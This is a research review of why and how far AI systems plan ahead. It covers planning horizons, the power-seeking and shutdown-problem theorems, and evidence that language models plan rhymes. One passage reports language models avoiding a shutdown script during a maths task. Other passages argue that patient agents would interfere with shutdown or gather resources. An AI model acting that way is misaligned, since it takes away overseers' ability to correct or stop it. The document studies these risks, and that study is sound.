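A planner may do better by looking less far ahead than the task seems to require. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the evaluation horizon, over which people judge the results, from the planning horizon, which the planner uses, and express both as discount factors. They generated random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, estimated a model of each from a limited number of observations, and judged the resulting policies with a discount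 factor of 0.99. Longer planning horizons always looked better when judged on the estimated model, but in the true environment performance improved only up to a point and then got worse.

The explanation is *overfitting*, mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. With γ = 0, the only optimal policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition probabilities (if there are no ties). Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the set that could be optimal for some transition probabilities, and that this set eventually contains almost all policies. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from many more policies, so chance errors in its model are more likely to make a bad one look best.

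Their bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model has two terms:

(γₑ − γ)Rmax / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2SAΠ / q) / 2n ).

Here γₑ is the discount factor used for evaluation and γ the one used for planning. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − q. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, and it rises with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 100. Because the second term shrinks only with the square root of n, keeping it constant would take at least ten thousand times as many observations. That is the worst case. In the experiments, increasing the number of observations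 from two to twenty was enough to lengthen the best planning horizon.

Newer planners show the same pattern. *HaM-World* reports a test on four simulated control tasks that varied the planner's search depth while keeping the trained model fixed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At a depth of 20, planning took more than three times as long as at the usual depth of 6, and performance was between 9 and 86 per cent worse on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it.

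Even an agent with a perfect model may have no reason to plan very far ahead. This has been studied closely in battery scheduling, where the aim is to charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the *effective planning horizon* as the length beyond which more information about the future brings no more profit. *How long is long enough?* (2024) uses a stricter notion, the *forecast horizon*, which is a planning period long enough that the decisions at its start are also optimal for a problem that never ends, whatever prices do afterwards. Such a horizon can exist because a battery has limited capacity. If every good plan has the battery full by six this evening, tomorrow's prices don't affect what to do this morning. More generally, Jiang, Singh and Tewari find in *On Structural Properties of MDPs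 that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that the loss from planning too briefly with an accurate model depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions.

As world models improve, the best planning horizon will tend to lengthen until it reaches the evaluation horizon or until looking further ahead brings no more gain. If today's planners are short-sighted because their models are poor, the protection this provides will weaken. A better model doesn't by itself lengthen a planner's horizon, but where results that take a long time to arrive are rewarded, it gives developers a reason to lengthen the horizon and makes training more likely to favour a longer one.

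### Why most goals might favour staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known formal argument that far-sighted agents will tend to take instrumental actions, such as keeping their options open or avoiding shutdown. They work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions in Markov decision processes with a finite number of states.

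They define *power* as the ability to achieve many different goals. A state's power is the best discounted total reward an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the current state's reward and rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

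"Most" also has an exact meaning, based on grouping each reward function with all the others that assign the same rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every group, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the other action.

A small example shows what γ has to do with this. A robot stands between an off switch and a door. If it presses the switch, it stays off for ever. The door leads through a corridor to 99 rooms, and the robot can stay for ever in whichever room it likes. Every state, including being off, has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the robot knows all the rewards. If the corridor is k steps long, the chance that the door is the better choice is

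(1 − γᵏ)/2 + 0.99γᵏ,

where 0.99 is the average reward of the best of the 99 rooms.

| Discount factor γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 94.1% | 67.1% |
| 0.99 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With γ = 0, the robot only compares being off with being in the corridor, so it is equally likely to prefer either. As γ rises, the rooms make the door more attractive. The longer the corridor, the higher γ must be before the rooms have much effect.

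The theorems are narrower than the example might suggest. Turner and colleagues have one result that covers every discount factor from 0 to 1, but it requires the options that follow one action to contain an exact copy of the options that follow the other, with the same timing, a symmetry they describe as hard to satisfy. Their result on shutdown applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. If these agents could settle in several different states, they tend not to end up in any particular one for ever. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't move to another state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

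Turner and colleagues prove that actions which strictly increase power at γ = 1 still do so for discount factors just below 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would then tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later extended some of the results on power to slightly suboptimal policies. Counting reward functions also gives little evidence about which ones people will use, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

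The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches more cautious conclusions from a similar starting point. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that rationality biases an agent with randomly selected desires towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and keeping more choices available later. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow distinguishes two ways of handling a series of decisions. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan for every contingency at the start and sticks to it, which makes the whole series a single decision. A *sophisticated* agent decides again at each step, taking into account what it expects to choose later. Gallow says he has proved that, given any two complete plans, a resolute agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either.

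This does not rule out a tendency towards power, as the robot with 99 rooms shows. With γ = 1, the robot has 100 complete plans and, for any two of them, is equally likely to prefer either one. However, 99 of the 100 begin with leaving the off switch alone. Gallow says he is not confident about what agents with random desires would do when an early action brings more control later.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but suggests that the claim may not predict very much. Ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing a good deal about its ultimate goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of obtaining absolute or near-absolute power.

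### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives a more direct argument about horizon. It considers an agent that has finished training and has preferences over whole sequences of states and actions. People can shut the agent down by pressing a button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it.

His first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed. Several of the conditions require consistency. For example, the agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must also prefer a higher chance of whatever it likes better, and it must not mind interfering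 with the button in itself. The only condition on lookahead is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. But its preference may concern distant results, so the agent is much like a one-step search with a value function.

His second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers discovering more facts to fewer, whether its working life is short or long. If it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either life, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare any two options and does so consistently, it can lack a preference between the two lives in at most 6 of these pairs.

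Thornley's third theorem is about patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose an agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, as it does when γ is above about 0.495. Suppose also that someone will press the shutdown button before the second step, and that preventing this would take the agent the whole first step. The agent can then either discover 50 facts and be shut down, or discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second. If it is indifferent to shutdown itself, this is the same choice as before, so it gives up the 50 facts to stay on. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90.

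The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Thornley therefore considers making agents impatient by giving them less reward for later discoveries. He finds the idea promising but thinks it always has a drawback, since agents generally need patience to be useful. He thinks an agent with no patience at all would seem to flail wildly.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight. Those 100 steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but about four days for an agent that acts once an hour. The same discount factor could therefore keep the robot focused on its next few movements and give the slower agent ample reason to interfere with a shutdown planned for tomorrow.

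The easiest condition to doubt is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. A system might similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thornley anticipates this objection and replies that the preference training produces might be too narrow or too weak. The agent might learn not to block the button in the ways its training covered, but still use misleading arguments to dissuade people from pressing it. Patience makes this worse, because a patient agent will put more effort into finding a method that its training missed.

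### Short horizons with instrumental actions, and long horizons without them

An agent doesn't need a long horizon to take instrumental actions that pay off quickly. *Human Control* (2023) formalises the shutdown problem with an AI system that makes only two decisions. The first can affect whether a person tells the system to shut down, and the second affects whether it shuts down. A system that will lose something by shutting down therefore has a reason to influence the person at the first decision, even if it looks no further ahead than the second.

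Experiments with language models have found something similar within a single short task. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown and continued with the problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

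These models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it, so a planning horizon of a few maths problems is enough to explain the results. Confusion about the instructions may also be part of the explanation. Thorstad reports that an interpretability team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down.

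An agent that counts only its immediate reward never takes an instrumental action for its later benefit. For an agent with a longer horizon, an action that reduces reward by c now and brings a benefit B after k steps is worth taking when γᵏB exceeds c, where γ is the discount factor. This means that γ must be above (c/B)^(1/k).

| Delay in steps | Lowest γ if the benefit is 3 times the cost | Lowest γ if the benefit is 1,000 times the cost |
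|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.9989 | 0.9931 |

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 would not give up a reward now for one three times as large a hundred steps later, but it would for one a thousand times as large. Discounting is therefore a weak safeguard against the instrumental actions that worry people most, which might give the agent a great deal of control over its surroundings. An absolute limit, beyond which rewards count for nothing, would rule out such an action if the gain came only after the limit, however large it was.

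A long horizon doesn't guarantee instrumental actions. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a plan is over from other kinds of preference. A planner with one of the other kinds might reject any plan in which it predicts that people will lose the ability to correct it along the way. If it looked a thousand steps ahead, it would reject many such plans that it would miss if it looked only ten steps ahead, so a longer lookahead would lead to fewer attempts to gain control.

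Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even when an agent cares about distant outcomes, the fact that something would help it reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

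One could reply, based on Thornley's third theorem, that such scruples have limited strength and that a patient agent puts more weight on what it would gain later by overriding them. This concern is serious if the agent trades its scruples off against results, but weaker if it treats them as conditions that every plan must meet, as the imagined planner does. An agent must therefore look beyond the present step to take instrumental actions for their results, but no particular length of horizon is sufficient to make it do so. In an agent that already wants distant outcomes, a longer horizon makes more instrumental actions worth taking and increases how much the agent will give up for them.

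## Whether next-token prediction trains only one step ahead

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a document. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. Each prediction is scored on only one token, but the score also changes how the model processes earlier tokens, so training can prepare the model for tokens more than one step ahead. Some language models, for example, choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

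When people say that language models plan ahead, they may mean any of three things:

- *Preparation*: at one token, the model computes something that it will use only at later tokens.
- *Text planning*: the model represents a word that it will write later, and this representation affects the words it writes before that one.
- *Steering*: the model chooses its words for their effects on the world, such as what a reader will do after reading them.

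Only steering is the kind of consequentialist behaviour that worries safety researchers. Text planning resembles it on a small scale, but its only outcome is the model's own text. A model can prepare information without choosing anything.

### How a later token trains earlier computation

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. A mechanism called attention lets the model also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, so its prediction after the ninth token can depend on what it computed at the third.

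Training measures the *loss* of each prediction, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the right token. It then computes the *gradient*, which tells how much a small change in each of the model's weights would raise or lower the total loss. The model uses the same weights at every position, but it helps to write θᵢ for the weights as they act at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient is then the sum of

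∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over every pair of positions in which j is the same as i or later. When j equals i, the loss on a prediction adjusts the computation at its own position. When j is later than i, the loss on a later prediction adjusts the computation at an earlier position. A text with 64 positions has 64 pairs with j equal to i and 2,016 with j later than i, though these counts don't show how large the terms are.

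Next-token training therefore concerns more than the present step. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why earlier hidden states contain information that is useful for later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for possible use in later predictions, even though it doesn't help with the current one. A model reading a recipe for four people would be pre-caching if it halved each quantity in case someone later asked for a version for two. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help later. For example, working out that a passage is in French helps to predict the next word and is still useful fifty words later.

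### Measuring the myopia gap

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained models with *myopic gradient descent*, which leaves out the gradient terms where j is later than i. The model can still read earlier hidden states, but training treats them as fixed, so a later loss can't change how the model computes them. Any help a myopically trained model gets from its past computation must come from breadcrumbs.

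The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. A model is myopic here if, with its past hidden states held fixed, no other weights for the current computation would lower the total loss across positions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic gradient descent reaches such a model under certain conditions, including that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Large neural networks don't meet that condition, so in practice researchers estimate the gap from two training runs.

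The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The right answer is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. A small transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once. It does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it, even though the current answer never uses that sine.

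| p | Chance that no later answer needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p, and a model that always answered zero would score 1.26. The ordinary models solved the task almost perfectly, while the myopic ones barely improved on answering zero. Wu and colleagues also used a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to the hidden state, to read the sine of the current number from the first layer of the ordinary models. Even at p = 0.01, where nine in ten of these sines would never be needed, the ordinary model computed them.

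Ordinary English gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier text. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the passage went on.

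The gap could be small even with a lot of pre-caching if the ordinary model lost nearly as much on its current predictions as it gained on later ones. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier tokens and only had to predict the next one. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary GPT-2's, so the ordinary model was sacrificing little on the current token to help with later ones. In a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what looks like preparation for later tokens.

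Larger models seem to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and found that the gap widened with size from the 70-million model upwards. This evidence is weaker because they lacked the data to train the larger models from scratch and instead continued training from ordinary pretrained weights. Some of the gap may therefore come from switching methods partway through. All the passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiments did not test preparation over longer distances.

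### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model can prepare for later text without representing any particular later word. Researchers can look for such a representation in rhyming verse, because a poet who leaves the rhyme until the last moment may find that no word fits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", produced the next, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the second line had begun, though they had expected the model to write word by word and deal with the rhyme at the end.

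They then suppressed the "rabbit" representation, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. These interventions are the important part of the evidence because they show that the early representation affected what the model later wrote.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises further results from the same work. In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with it 70 per cent of the time. But the researchers found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after learning to predict text,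 so this experiment can't show which stage of training produced the planning.

An early representation of a rhyme isn't necessarily pre-caching, because it may also help to predict the very next word. Human poets choose the middle of a line to suit its end, so a good guess at the rhyme helps to predict the words before it. A representation of "rabbit" could therefore be a breadcrumb, which myopic training could in principle produce too. The myopia gap and the rhyme experiments measure different things, and a small gap doesn't rule out text planning.

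### When a predictable future is a plan

Researchers can often read a model's later words from its earlier hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model planned them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's output far in advance, although the model needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that a representation of a later word cause the model both to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

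Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model that is going to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" has to write "an" first. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it should, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, Hanna and Ameisen found features, or recurring patterns of activity, that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Removing such features made the model worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them in cases where models had failed produced many more correct answers, while strengthening random features did not. This is good evidence of text planning, though only about one word ahead.

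The models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound-related features at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. But the models did little to fit the earlier words of the second line to the new rhyme. With the intervention still on, a model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme after the line's original words as after the words it had written under the intervention. In the circuits they examined, the model mostly began the second line without using the rhyme and looked back for the right sound as it neared the end of the line.

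Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the second line of each couplet a model had written, deleted its last word, removed the first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should fill in that rhyme more often than chance, and every model did. When they had pushed the model towards a different rhyme while it wrote the line, it filled in that rhyme instead, at a similar rate. In one couplet about a house built of "reddish brick", the second line originally ended with "enduring every trick". After the push towards "-ain", the model favoured "enduring sun and rain".

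The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept the intervention on during their main comparison. Both strongly influence the rhyme, so a small contribution from the words in between would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any information about the rhyme had to come from the remaining words. Many models probably adapt the line slightly to its ending, rather than composing the whole line to lead to a word they have already chosen.

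Both results are also consistent with a weaker kind of plan than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the interventions by Maar and colleagues acted on the last word of the first line, which may only change the word the model has to rhyme with. The model could then look up that word when needed, without choosing an ending in advance. Interventions at the line break, after the model has read the first line and before it writes the second, can provide stronger evidence of an advance choice, but they had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

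Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break in models with up to 70 billion weights. They could read the coming rhyme there with probes, more clearly in larger models. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the resulting lines took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, even though probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line. The figure of 63 per cent comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78, but the difference from the other two models is far too large to be sampling error.

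In small models, what the model computes at the line break seems to have almost no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. He replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with what it had computed there for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. When he inserted a chosen word at the line break, it usually became the first word of the new line and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies rather than a refutation, since his models are much smaller and he had to find the relevant features by a different method.

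The same model can plan in some tasks and improvise in others. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet and found no representation of its final word, "habit", that affected the earlier words. The model did sometimes plan in short programming tasks. When it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma partly because of a "1" that it would need eight tokens later. Suppressing the representation of "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The version without instruction training also planned, but less successfully, which suggests that prediction alone can produce some planning and that later training improves it. Maar and colleagues also found signs of planning in models without instruction training, and stronger signs in models with it.

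### How far ahead the evidence reaches

In most ordinary prose, there may be little to plan. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict what models would write in continuations of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was about what word frequencies alone would give. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The control makes a general habit of planning less plausible, but it doesn't prove that models represent nothing further ahead, because a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form.

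The distance also depends on the task in the training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar task, what a model computed before it began to write related mainly to the next few tokens. In path-finding, it also contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, even when the model was trained only on next-token prediction. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when models generated random samples, the information about future tokens fell sharply with distance but grew as the models produced more output. Both findings are correlations, so some of what they measure may resemble the case of the model that counts in twos.

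Ordinary next-token training also leaves room for improvement on tasks that need foresight. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model run several steps ahead internally before outputting a token, and trained those steps against the tokens that followed. The model did substantially better on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task than it did with standard training. The method also gives the model extra computation, so looking ahead may not account for all of the gain.

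Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn and may appear only after the model has exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss. Citing earlier work, they add that next-token prediction training may also weaken the incentive to plan. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect models to face more pressure to plan when they are trained with rewards for text they generate themselves.

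### Why fixed text gives no reward for steering

*Teacher forcing*, the practice of always supplying the correct earlier text, also explains why prediction doesn't directly train steering. Suppose a story reaches the words "the detective opened the", and in the training data the next word is "door" 70 per cent of the time and "letter" 30 per cent. Suppose too that the rest of the story is harder to predict after "door" (a total loss of 40) than after "letter" (a total loss of 20).

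Although the text that follows "letter" is easier to predict, a model cannot reduce its later loss by exaggerating the chance of that word, because the author has already written the rest of the story. The average loss on the remainder is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34, whatever the model predicts here. Giving "letter" 90 per cent instead of 30 would only raise the average loss on this word from 0.61 to 1.64. The accurate forecast of 70 and 30 per cent is therefore the best one.

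If instead the model wrote the story itself and training counted the loss on everything that followed, choosing "letter" 90 per cent of the time would cut the average later loss from 34 to 22. "Letter" would become an instrumental action, like the key in the coin-and-key example.

Later positions in a passage read the hidden states computed at earlier ones, so the gradient from a later loss can train the model to store information that will be useful anywhere later in the passage. But the gradient can't reward a prediction for changing the later text when that text is fixed before the model predicts it. This limit doesn't hold where predictions can influence what they predict.

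A model trained on prediction could still write text that steers people, because it imitates writers who do. Fundraisers choose their words to get donations, so a model that predicts fundraising letters well will tend to write persuasive ones. It could do this by representing how fundraisers write, without choosing words for their effect on the reader. To find out which is happening, an experimenter would have to change what a letter would achieve without changing what a person would probably write, and see whether the model's wording changed. The experiments on rhymes, articles and code intervene only on representations of later words, so they are evidence of preparation and short-range text planning, but not of steering.

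## Whether long-horizon outcome rewards supply the horizon

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for how its actions change what happens next, which training on fixed text can't do. Developers now use it to train language models on tasks with many steps, often with only an *outcome reward*, which depends on the result of the whole sequence of actions. Distant results therefore affect which actions the model learns to take. But the model could take those actions out of habit, so the reward alone doesn't determine how far ahead it plans or what goals it has.

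### How one reward reaches the first action

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy gradient*. The model attempts a task, the trainer scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions followed by better results than expected become more likely. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write the common methods in a single form. The adjustment is the average, over many attempts, of

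Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Qₜ − bₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely. Qₜ is an estimate of the total reward from step t onwards. The *baseline* bₜ is a reference value, such as the average result. The update makes the action more likely if Qₜ is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

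Because Qₜ includes all later rewards, a reward at the end of the task counts towards the first action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 actions later would keep less than 1 per cent of its weight. But in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the model's final answer, developers typically set γ to 1. The final reward then counts at full weight for the first action, however long the task is, so the optimisation horizon is the whole episode.

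### One score for every action

GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It uses the final score of each attempt as Qₜ for every action in that attempt, and the average score of the group as the baseline. Suppose a model tries four times to repair a program and succeeds once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Every action in the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75, and every action in the other three gets −0.25. (GRPO usually also divides these weights by the spread of the scores, which leaves their signs unchanged.)

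The successful attempt may have included a pointless search through an unrelated file. GRPO reinforces that search as strongly as the edit that fixed the fault. Over many attempts these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out, because a pointless search is about as common in failures as in successes.

In long tasks, it takes far more attempts to average out the noise from later actions. Suppose a model makes the right first move, then has a 95 per cent chance of getting each later action right, and a single mistake ruins the result. With ten actions left, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With a hundred left, it succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, so it nearly always fails even after the right first move. Jiang, Li and colleagues warn that this noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They report that GRPO trains stably on short interactions but often becomes unstable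 on longer ones, where performance can suddenly collapse.

The shared baseline can make the noise worse. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a research question succeed, but only a tenth succeed if the first search fails. After a failed first search, GRPO still uses a baseline of 0.5, when the right one is 0.1. The average square of Qₜ − bₜ, which measures the noise, is then 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the right baseline and 0.10 for no baseline. PPO, an older method, reduces this problem by training a value function to estimate the model's chance of success at each step. This makes training more stable but slower, because the value function has to become accurate first.

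The length of the training episodes therefore limits how far back training can assign credit, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns about its early actions. A model trained on tasks with hundreds of steps may have learned mostly from the last few dozen.

### Training an agent to take the key

In the coin-and-key example, the agent can take a coin worth 1 now or a key that opens a box worth 3 two steps later. Suppose that during training the agent takes the key with probability p and, once it has the key, opens the box with probability q. With γ = 1, the coin earns 1 and the key earns 3q on average. For a simple agent with one adjustable number that determines p, the average push towards the key is

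p(1 − p)(3q − 1).

If the agent starts by choosing at random (p = 0.5) and always opens the box once it has the key (q = 1), the push is 0.5, so the agent learns to take the key. If the trainer instead credits each action only with its immediate reward, the push is −0.25 and the agent learns to take the coin. The two cases have the same agent and environment and differ only in the optimisation horizon.

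An untrained agent might wander with the key and open the box only one time in five. Taking the key then earns 0.6 on average, so even a whole-episode reward pushes the agent towards the coin at first. As p falls, the agent has fewer chances to learn how to use the key, and the push in either direction gets weaker. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to work towards a distant result only if the agent reaches that result often enough in training. Language models have an advantage because they have already learned from human text how people carry out many long tasks.

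### Habit, lookahead or preference

A policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely without specifying how the network should arrive at them. Training that favours the key could produce any of the following, alone or together:

- *Habit*: the agent takes keys in situations where taking them led to reward in training.
- *Internal lookahead*: the agent represents what taking the key will lead to, and this affects its choice.
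- *Preference for the outcome*: the agent favours having the contents of the box, and chooses whatever it expects to obtain them, even in situations unlike its training.

All of them earn the same reward in training. As before, an experimenter can test for habit by emptying the box. A preference should be visible when the usual means no longer work. For example, if the key no longer fits, an agent that wants the contents might look for another way into the box, although training never rewarded it for that.

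A habit doesn't satisfy the horizon premise, because the distant reward that created it has no effect on the agent's choice now. Lookahead gives the agent a long lookahead horizon, at least in tasks like those it was trained on. A preference also gives it a goal horizon, but the policy gradient doesn't specify where that horizon ends. The agent might want what is in this box, or it might want the contents of boxes in general, including boxes it won't encounter until after the episode.

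The online essay *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metrics used in training from the target states an agent steers towards. It points out that if an agent's training stops before deployment, only the choice of actions continues to be optimised. Any concern with distant outcomes must then come from what training left in the network.

### Why training might favour planning

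Ngo and colleagues expect training on long tasks to produce more than habits. They argue that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data. For example, a task with 20 successive choices between two options has about a million possible sequences. An agent can't try them all, but if it has learned what each choice leads to, it may be able to work out a good sequence it has never tried. Ngo and colleagues expect developers to build networks capable of such planning because it is so useful for long tasks, and they expect training to push these networks towards goals of their own. They consider it an open question how far existing networks already plan this way.

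They also think that these goals could extend beyond the situations in training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. A more capable model might likewise follow instructions that take much longer to carry out than any in its training. Similarly, people's wish for approval from those around them can grow into a wish for the approval of later generations. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler for a network to represent than one with a limit, just as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English".

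The argument for planning is strongest when training tasks vary widely, because habits can be enough when the same situations recur. The argument for longer goals rests largely on analogy. The French example shows that a learned behaviour can spread to another language. This is some reason to expect such behaviour to spread to longer periods too, but it doesn't show that it does.

Ngo and colleagues observe that many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training might also reinforce this consistently until it becomes a goal in itself. An agent with this goal would gather money or computing power even if it never considered their later uses. An observer could easily mistake this behaviour for instrumental action with a long horizon.

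### Whether reward becomes the goal

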